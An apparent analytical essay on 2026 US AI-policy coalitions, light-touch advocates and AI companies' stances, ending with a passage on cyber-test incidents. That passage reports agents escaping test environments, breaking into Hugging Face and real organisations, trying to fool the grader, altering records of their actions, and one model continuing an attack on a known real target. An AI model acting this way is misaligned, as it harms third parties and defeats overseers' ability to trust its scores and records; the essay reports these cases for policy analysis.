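Americans for Responsible Innovation works with partners who seldom work with each other. In late 2025 it publicised a letter in which former officials and other security experts supported the GAIN AI Act. The bill would make chip sellers fill orders from American customers before selling advanced chips to countries of concern, as MacKenzie explains in *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*. The group also joined Public Citizen, Encode and a local chapter of the progressive network Indivisible in a petition urging Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, not to cosponsor a bill that would block state AI laws. More than 3,800 Massachusetts voters signed it.

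Encode is strongest in the state legislatures. Sneha Revanur founded it when she was 15, and over six years it has grown from a youth organisation to the centre of a coalition of conservative family groups, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers. It campaigned for SB 53 and for New York's RAISE Act. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, used to work at the Action Fund.

Encode promotes transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as ways to improve safety without adding much restriction. When the White House was considering mandatory approval of models in 2026, free-market critics objected that approval would create a false sense of security. Calvin did not reject approval outright, but he stressed that developers must also keep monitoring and changing a model after its release.

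The Secure AI Project also works on state legislation. It co-sponsored SB 53 with Encode. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that helps a legislator develop the bill and promotes it.

The demand for a halt comes from the Future of Life Institute. In a March 2023 open letter, it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. No pause followed. In 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

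The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), which summarises a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, has since quoted both texts as grounds for stopping the construction of AI data centres. The institute also signed the September letter, which calls for neither a pause nor a ban. Supporting minimum requirements does not set back an organisation that wants a ban, unless Congress enacts them and considers the matter closed.

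### From disclosure to a ban

All advocates of strict regulation want enforceable duties, but they differ widely on what those duties should be. The Illinois law requires developers to disclose their safety practices, report incidents and submit to audits. A company could pay $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a considerably stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a programme to test the most advanced systems for dangerous behaviour, and would require developers to take part. Those who did not comply would owe at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). After a week, they would owe more than twice the largest Illinois fine for a single violation.

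Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, with their bill of September 23, 2026 to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. When Sanders announced the plan on September 3, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued that day, proposed a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier systems throughout their development. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to defeat shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The sponsors compare the bill's prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

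The definition in the summary covers any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Models on sale in 2026 already match skilled people at many tasks, including a good deal of programming, so a court could reasonably find that it covers existing products. The agency would then have to supervise their destruction. Cappelletti describes the later bill as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability, which is narrower, but somebody would still have to decide which abilities count and which humans to compare. The definition's other branch, the capability to disempower humanity, is even harder to apply because nobody can test for it directly. Evaluators would have to infer it from smaller experiments.

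The pause has no fixed end, because its length depends on how fast the new agency writes its rules. American developers would have to pause for 30 months if the agency took as long as the Center for AI Policy's bill allowed for rules on the most dangerous systems.

Sanders and Casar say they are holding the companies to their own promises. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if a system went beyond their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. These promises support a conditional pause but not a permanent ban, since each company reserved the right to continue once its safeguards had caught up. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which preceded the bill, was also conditional, so the bill is stricter on this point.

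Some people inside the industry want the ban anyway. A researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team endorsed the bill, as did a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who spoke for himself and thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support shows that some insiders share the fear, but it is weaker evidence of how common the view is among their colleagues, because people choose whether to sign such statements.

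The usual objection is that China would carry on while the United States stopped. Sanders answers that the two countries must negotiate, as Ronald Reagan did with Mikhail Gorbachev over nuclear weapons. The bill would make an international ban official American policy. This conflicts with the position of the Action Fund, which in 2025 wanted to outcompete and deter China. The two approaches could use the same tools, because a treaty would need a way to track chips. But the United States would struggle to persuade China to accept inspections while openly preparing cyber operations against Chinese AI projects.

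Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The Democratic victories in November improve its chances only a little, since most Democrats have not endorsed a ban and Trump could veto one. After the election, Sanders declared AI a national emergency and again called for a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The same article cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Both the Illinois law and the Sanders bill could count as guardrails, so the poll doesn't show which the public would prefer.

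### Whose harms come first, and whose money

Consumer advocates often oppose the same bills as the safety groups, but for different reasons. When House members proposed a three-year preemption of state AI laws in June 2026, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America wanted Congress to protect people's data, pocketbooks, livelihoods and communities. He said the bill would let companies act with impunity while in many cases stopping states from protecting people, according to the group's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”* (2026). A safety group could have agreed with most of his criticism of the bill without sharing his specific concerns.

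Congress would strain the alliance if it offered strict rules for frontier models in exchange for overriding state laws on hiring, chatbots or pricing. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years might accept, but a consumer group would lose the laws it cares about most in return for protection against a danger it considers less important. The signers of the September letter committed themselves against this trade by asking for a federal floor, but they have not yet had to choose over an actual bill.

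Some writers on the left distrust the alarm about AI. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argue that officials could use existing laws, and that Anthropic and OpenAI's heavy spending could be the real reason they talk of a slowdown. The suspicion is fair, because a company that is spending heavily may welcome a rule that also slows its rivals. But the danger could be real whatever the motive. The companies' models had entered outside systems without permission, and existing law is better at punishing such intrusions than at preventing them.

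The populists, who care most about who controls AI, want to make it politically damaging to take the industry's money, according to Gage. Sanders combines their view with fear of catastrophe. In June 2026 he proposed a public wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The ban would work against that bill, because stock in those companies would be worth less if the government stopped their most advanced work. The data centre bill combines the two causes more consistently. It would halt construction until Congress passed laws to protect workers, privacy and civil rights as well as humanity's future.

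Data centres also worry people who rarely think about superintelligence. In a poll that Cappelletti cites, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Safety groups can gain allies from this concern, but a law that moved data centres away from towns or made them pay for their own electricity could satisfy many of those allies without making AI models safer.

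The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and its allies are just as divided over working with AI companies. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin, and a sheriff's deputy came to his home while he was having dinner with his wife. The episode brought Encode more attention than it had ever had, and Revanur had to decide how hard to fight a company she would have to negotiate with for years. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic later supported the Illinois bill, which a leader of Encode called the strongest AI safety law in the country. Their support is good evidence that cooperation can produce more than disclosure. But the companies may have backed the bill because they found it acceptable, and they might not support a law that let officials block their products.

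The Public First network, which supports candidates who favour safety rules, has received large donations from Anthropic. To a populist who considers AI companies' money corrupting, that looks like the industry choosing its own regulator. The populists are open to a similar criticism, since Gage lists AI-industry employees among the donors to one of their committees, Guardrails Alliance. They could reply that an employee's donation reflects the company's interests less than a donation from the company itself.

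The two factions also disagree about Republicans. The safety faction wants both parties to take up the issue, while the populists want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so the populists can't turn their approach into federal law before then without his signature or many Republican votes to override him.

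## Who wants a light touch, and where do the AI companies stand?

Trump's veto protects an approach to technology policy that is older than his presidency. Free-market think tanks, venture investors, trade associations and his administration want government to punish people who do harm with AI and to leave developers mostly free to build it. They disagree about how much developers should disclose. Since spring 2026, the administration has also held back models that its stated policy would have allowed. The largest developers now fit neither side neatly. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements, and Anthropic's chief executive called for AI capabilities to advance more slowly.

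### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, now a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave the light-touch doctrine its name and much of its content. He wrote a book on "permissionless innovation", which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) described as the idea that people can innovate "without first waiting for permission or clearance". In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, Thierer, O'Sullivan and Russell applied the idea to AI, arguing that government should allow experiments by default unless someone could make a compelling case that an invention would bring serious harm.

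Under the doctrine, a start-up needs no licence to sell software that helps landlords choose tenants. Civil rights law already applies if the software turns away Black applicants. Fraud law would apply if the company lied to its customers, and product-liability law if a faulty AI product injured someone. Regulators act once they have evidence of harm, and new rules only fill gaps in existing law. A new rule in this case would cover tenant screening but not the general-purpose model underlying the software, which other customers use for other work. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, compares regulating every use of AI alike to putting power stations and toasters under one rulebook.

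Any rules on how developers build the model itself would come from Congress. An article in Lawfare explains why by pointing to California's pork rules, which led pig farmers around the country to change their practices even though they could have raised separate pigs for California. A developer can't divide a training run by state, so one state's training rules would in effect apply everywhere.

The doctrine works well for the tenant software, because the harm begins with a customer and the victim can sue, but less well for frontier models. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet inside the company, before any customer was involved. Hacking is already illegal, but prosecutors usually have to prove intent, which is difficult when no person ordered the break-in. The exception for serious harm could cover such cases. The two sides therefore differ mainly over what counts as a compelling case,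 and over whether developers or their critics have to make it.

### The internet as a model

Light-touch advocates cite American internet policy of the 1990s as proof that their approach works. R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* describes a firm break with the command-and-control rules of the analog era, followed by one of the greatest bursts of economic activity in history. President Clinton announced the policy in his 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce. Many people doubted that the internet would matter much, including the economist Paul Krugman, who predicted in 1998 that its economic impact would be no greater than the fax machine's.

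Huddleston (2026), in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, drew the lesson for the Cato Institute that anyone who claims to know where AI is going in 2026 is like someone who claimed to know in 1996 where the internet was going. The first Trump administration kept to the same approach in its AI principles, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will the White House’s AI Policies Lead to Permissionless Innovation?*

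However, the Clinton administration evidently thought that commerce needed some law. In a passage of its framework quoted in Rinehart (2024), *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better*, it complained that the internet "lacks a predictable legal environment". In 1996 Congress also passed Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Internet companies therefore grew up with a special exemption from existing law, whereas the light-touch side says that existing law should apply to AI in full. Krugman's mistake also gives the light-touch side little support, because he underestimated a new technology and safety advocates accuse the light-touch side of doing the same.

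### What the think tanks want from government

In a four-part programme first published in 2023, Huddleston argues that government should check whether existing rules already cover a concern, prevent a patchwork of state laws, improve people's understanding of AI, and put safeguards on its own use of data and AI. The last part restrains officials instead of companies, which is typical of libertarians.

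The Cato Institute supported more active measures when the White House proposed a national framework in March 2026. It wanted national security agencies to hire enough technical experts to understand frontier models. It also favoured releasing more federal data and creating regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under relaxed rules. It proposed giving workers who lose their jobs to AI small, unrestricted cash grants within weeks. It wanted Congress to go further than the White House and declare that training AI on copyrighted works is fair use. It argued that waiting for the courts would mostly hurt newcomers, because the biggest laboratories already have large amounts of data.

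These groups also want a new federal law. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that Congress had to act promptly on a clear national policy. In October 2026, Cato's Juan Londoño reviewed a proposal from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat. He wrote in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026) that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, but only as a "unifying, preemptive statute". On this view, a federal law would be worth having mainly because it would replace the state laws.

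*Radical Optionality* also describes Thierer as wanting government to enforce existing laws and encourage "soft law", such as voluntary technical standards. This explains why Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies a positive step in many ways, but thought it left questions open.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute belongs to the same camp. He complained about the powers that the Center for AI Policy's bill gave officials, but those complaints would not apply to a law in which Congress wrote the duties itself. Some people on the right have tried to write such a law. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, drafted a statute that would set national obligations for developers. It would let states keep their authority over how people use AI and their general laws on contracts, civil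 rights, consumer protection and crime.

### Investors and trade associations

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published the most detailed light-touch programme, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, in late 2025. It would have Congress confirm that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law all cover AI. The Justice Department and other agencies would look for gaps, and Congress would give them the money and experts to bring cases. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services, and parents of teenagers would get controls over privacy, content and hours of use. A new national institute would offer computing power and data to start-ups and researchers.

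The firm suggests that a federal office address catastrophic risk by testing models for dangerous abilities, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and "the ability to evade human control". It thus accepts that government should study what models can do, as well as what people do with them. But the roadmap does not specify what a developer would have to do if the office found a dangerous ability. The firm also suggests an antitrust exemption so that companies could warn each other about cybercrime.

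Its transparency rule is similarly thin. The developer of a powerful base model would publish who built it, when it was released and what period its training data covers. It would also list the model's intended uses, the kinds of input and output it handles, its languages and its terms of use. The firm compares this to a nutrition label and warns that the Constitution may bar the government from requiring disclosures that are controversial or unduly burdensome. A company could publish everything on the list without revealing that its model had broken into someone else's computers, whereas California's SB 53 requires a safety plan and reports of critical incidents.

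The venture capital firm a16z says it speaks for "Little Tech", its name for start-ups. Its *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* argues that differing state laws may burden large platforms but could cripple small companies, which have to take engineers off their products to deal with each new law. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) also argues that the burden is heavier for small firms, because they have fewer sales over which to spread a fixed cost.

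The argument is sound, but it fits the firm's own proposal badly. Under the roadmap, Congress would govern how developers build models, and states would keep control over harmful uses. Most start-ups build applications on other companies' models, so fifty sets of rules on uses would hurt them most. SB 53's heaviest duties fall only on very large developers, and few start-ups are close to that size. Removing such state laws would mainly help large developers. Start-ups would gain only indirectly, if strict laws would otherwise have made the models they rely on more expensive or delayed their release. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, also doubts the firm's concern for small companies, because its co-founder Marc Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years.

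Trade associations make much the same case for their members. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, and TechNet both favour one federal framework over differing state laws. This position also suits an association whose members disagree, because companies that want strict rules and companies that want hardly any can both support it. NetChoice also challenges laws in court, and its free speech case against social media laws in Florida and Texas reached the Supreme Court in 2024. Associations and think tanks share people as well as ideas. Thierer (2024) told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that he had recently served on an AI commission of the US Chamber of Commerce.

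### Light touch in words, intervention in practice

The Trump administration's stated policy follows the doctrine closely. Its 2025 AI Action Plan called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy", and in March 2026 the administration sent Congress a framework for a national law. Under the framework, Congress would override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and would not create a new AI regulator. Existing agencies would supervise AI in their own fields. States could still protect children and consumers, prevent fraud, and decide where data centres go. The Center for Data Innovation's *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy* (2026) welcomed the framework and called on Congress to turn it into a light-touch law.

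In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with cyber capabilities that Bullock calls unprecedented. He describes a remarkable shift among officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks. According to the Civitas Institute, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested in May that models might need a process like the Food and Drug Administration's before release. Such a process would have been licensing or close to it.

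The executive order that followed in June stopped well short of Hassett's idea and was, on paper, a win for the light-touch side. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it invites companies to submit unreleased frontier models for government assessment up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

In practice, officials intervened. Export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of public access and ended only after weeks of talks, during which Anthropic added cybersecurity safeguards. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners. It released the model widely in July, after getting what it called a green light from the government, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation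 (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". ARI campaigns for binding rules and so has an interest in making this claim, but the Anthropic and OpenAI cases support it.

In September, the administration's actions again did not match its words. Lau and colleagues report that Trump dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax" and promised that his administration would not "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry. His adviser David Sacks also publicly rejected the companies' warnings, according to White in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. Within two weeks, Trump signed a safety accord with the same companies.

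### Where the light-touch side divides

Libertarians and national-security conservatives disagree about what to do when a model looks dangerous. In May 2026 Londoño warned the administration against abandoning its approach, writing that if it met every advance with panic and heavier regulation, it would not have much of a policy. In August he criticised the White House's testing framework, which was voluntary, open only to invited companies and unpublished. In a passage that the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* reproduces, he argued that tests are supposed to reassure people that a model is safe, and that a secret process can't do that. More than two dozen advocates from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to LaCasse, so libertarians and safety groups were, unusually, asking for the same thing.

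Libertarians also distrust the government as a customer. Cato objected on free speech grounds to the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. It noted the apparent hypocrisy, since the administration's own framework asks Congress to stop officials from coercing AI companies over content. National-security conservatives worry more about how adversaries could use AI models than about government pressure on AI companies.

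Transparency divides the light-touch side more clearly. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. It praises the bill for leaving today's technical standards out of the statute, because they would soon be out of date. The bill would also override new state laws on the same subjects, which makes it easier for conservatives to support. The foundation's support suggests that some conservatives would accept real duties for developers in return for a single set of rules.

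Others who want a light touch reject even the state disclosure laws. Tech Policy Press' *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act* criticises New York's RAISE Act for rigid definitions and thresholds that will probably become outdated. It favours having a federal body collect reports on different AI initiatives for Congress to learn from. In *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, McGarry (2026) calls the laws of California, Colorado and New York heavy-handed and the thinking behind them "myopically obsessed with safety".

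Many Republicans in the states don't want Washington to stop them from regulating AI. Brandon Guffey, a Republican in South Carolina's legislature, wrote a letter against curbs on state AI laws, and nearly 300 state lawmakers signed it. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said of his own AI proposals, "We have a right to do this", according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley’s Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*. These Republicans are closer to the safety groups than to the White House on who should write the rules.

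After the Democrats' victories in November 2026, Londoño (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a compromise was possible. The new Congress wants to regulate, but Trump can veto anything he considers heavy-handed, so a narrow law might be the only kind both could accept. The argument depends on Trump favoring a light touch, and he did not do so consistently in 2026.

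### OpenAI asks for rules

In less than a year, OpenAI went from asking California for lighter regulation to proposing federal requirements for developers. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant with its rules if they had signed up to a comparable federal or European arrangement. In *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, from June 2026, OpenAI argues that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match. Its main proposal is a compulsory pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests models.

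The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that under that plan, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few testers to meet the deadline, a company could therefore meet its legal duty by waiting.

After its agents broke into outside systems in July, OpenAI went further. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that Altman told people on Capitol Hill he supported legislation to slow AI development. In August the company asked California to add rules to SB 53, according to Fortune (2026). One would require developers to promptly notify in writing any organisation whose security their models had broken through.

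The fullest statement came on September 9 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation before Congress adjourned. He wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents. He also wanted governments to track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors without human direction. Governments should also agree on safety standards for when development should slow or stop, he wrote, but he did not say who would enforce a stop.

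Lehane kept two light-touch positions. He wanted the rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories and not to restrict open-weight models, which he said compete mostly on cost and control rather than raw capability. But he disagreed with the light-touch side about the states. He encouraged them to pass similar laws that Congress could later adopt, an approach he called "reverse federalism", while Andreessen Horowitz and the White House want Congress to limit the states.

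He also endorsed four California bills, and admitted that OpenAI had not supported some of them before. The legislature had already passed all four, and Newsom signed two of them the same day, so the endorsements are weak evidence of the company's position. Its support for independent audits in Massachusetts is better evidence, because that bill was still under consideration.

### Amodei calls for a slower pace

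Three days after Lehane's statement, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the whole industry to slow the rate at which models gain capabilities. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. His second was the July incident at OpenAI, in which a group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

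His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so they could check its safety work and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government support where the law would prevent such agreements. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever other companies did.

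Amodei was not asking for a halt to training. He thought the 2023 pause letter made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He argued that researchers can see what goes wrong by studying current models, so an extra year or two would be useful. He can only guess whether that would be enough, though few people are better placed to do so.

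Altman replied the same day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs a rival laboratory, posted "Dario is right," but neither he nor Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made a similar commitment. On September 25 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Because those decisions cost money, they are stronger evidence of sincerity than any essay.

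Company staff asked for something similar before their bosses did. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They said each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) found the same reasoning among executives. A company that slows alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, so it has a reason to want a rule that binds them all.

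A leading AI company would want a rule that slows the whole industry if it were frightened or if it wanted to keep its lead. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks the call for a slower pace may be sincere but would still be strategically useful to the leading laboratories. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports the related criticism that regulation could make it harder for smaller competitors to keep up. An agreement among rivals to hold back also raises antitrust concerns because it may count as a cartel. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver, and four paying users of AI chatbots soon filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of illegally coordinating the slowdown.

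In November, Amodei (2026) turned his plan into proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Legal limits on the speed of AI research would go far beyond anything in SB 53. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

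### Google, Meta and the lobbying

Google and Meta have committed themselves to less. Google has published its own blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI, and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay. Meta, which has released many of its models openly, has been more resistant. In 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Both Google and Meta signed Trump's accord in September 2026, but a company that opposes regulation has good reason to sign a voluntary promise that might make a law less likely.

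On the day of Lehane's statement in September, OpenAI repeated its public position privately, emailing congressional offices to urge them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps to fund Leading the Future, the super PAC network linked to the nonprofit Build American AI. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the network wants a single national framework and campaigns against lawmakers who push tougher rules. Brockman's donations are not company policy, but they help to defeat the kind of legislator whose bills OpenAI now endorses.

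Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz fund the same network. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, adds that former partners of the firm took important government jobs and that the firm successfully pushed for the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. Johnston writes for a group that campaigns against the firm, so his account is hostile. The roadmap promises to protect the states' power to police harmful uses of AI, but Johnston charges that the firm was meanwhile working to weaken state AI laws.

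Anthropic's lobbying has been milder than the essays of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September he warned in an essay of a danger 6 to 12 months away, but the company's October draft bill would let officials act only against imminent risks.

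## Is there a good case for binding rules before a disaster?

Groups that want strict rules think that officials who wait for an imminent danger, as Anthropic's draft bill would require, will often act too late. Their argument has five premises: AI could do severe harm, developers would bear only part of it, outsiders cannot see the risk, cautious developers lose ground to competitors, and courts act after the damage. Events in 2026 provided good evidence for the premises about outsiders and competition, but much less about how likely a catastrophe is. The value of any rule depends on that likelihood and on whether the rule would work.

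### What AI models did during tests in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. To measure their full ability, it had turned off safeguards that its public products carry. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study AI risks, later identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and broke into OpenAI's internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

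OpenAI wrote in July that the models had been looking for the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task, though not in the way the test's designers intended. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting those answers. They also tried to alter the records of their own actions. Nobody had told them to do this, but they were pursuing a good test score, which is very different from setting out to hurt people.

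OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, about one in 23,500, in which models got into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but because of a setup error they did. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That fits most of what happened, but one older model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, whereas the newest model stopped. Anthropic rightly warns that three isolated cases can't show whether newer models behave better.

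Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts and found a fourth case. The same outside contractor had built all four tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Meta reported that one of its models, told to attack a fictitious company, had broken into a real one with the same name. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traced that incident to the same contractor. The British government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The setup error can't explain all of these, because the British testers had deliberately given Anthropic's model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

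After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that they showed the risk was no longer hypothetical but did not establish an industry pattern. The later cases make a pattern harder to deny, although one contractor's mistakes account for several of them.

The record of voluntary safeguards is mixed. Several rich companies knew they were testing their models' ability to attack computers, yet failed to contain the tests or to notice quickly when containment failed. That is a serious failure in work the companies themselves consider essential to safety. But they had deliberately removed some protections for these tests, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how well safeguards work on public products, and they don't prove that compulsory safeguards would have held. Anthropic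 also told the victims and the public what had happened, although it could have kept quiet to protect its image, since neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

### How likely is severe harm?

No company reported a death, or damage close to the $1 billion in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Sceptics can reasonably say that people caught the models misbehaving and the companies fixed the faults. Advocates of binding rules see the same events as near misses, because a more capable group of agents could do more damage before anyone stopped it.

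Tests of what models can do give the advocates some support. In February and March 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to see whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to shut it down. The report also documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder.

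METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The 1,200 agents that coordinated at OpenAI in July came close to the small rogue deployment METR had described, so its forecast was at least right about the direction of change. OpenAI also cites a British evaluation in which recent models were increasingly able to sustain long, complex cyber operations.

These tests can show whether a model is able to break into a network, but that is far from enough to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Nobody can calculate how often such models will cause a trillion dollars of damage, because it has never happened.

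Expert opinion is the usual substitute. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When the question specified that people would be unable to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%, even though that narrower event should be less likely, so the answers were evidently not precise forecasts. Only about 15% of the people contacted took part, and the survey predates every model in the 2026 incidents. Still, it shows that concern about extinction was common in the field before those incidents.

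Some people who have worked on the technology give higher figures. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at above 10%. The writer Newport quotes this estimate in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People* to attack the company for continuing its work anyway.

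Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). He therefore gave up money to issue his warning, which makes it hard to dismiss as marketing. But a sincere person can still be wrong, and people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to resign over it. Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. That is a fair criticism of the warning's usefulness, but it doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

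Severe harm is therefore possible on the evidence, but estimates of its probability differ by far more than any survey can resolve.

### Who would bear the loss

Invented numbers can illustrate the economic part of the argument. Suppose a developer's models have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the company is worth $50 billion, its owners can lose no more than that, because shareholders are not personally liable for a company's debts. Their expected loss is therefore $50 million a year, and other people bear the remaining $950 million.

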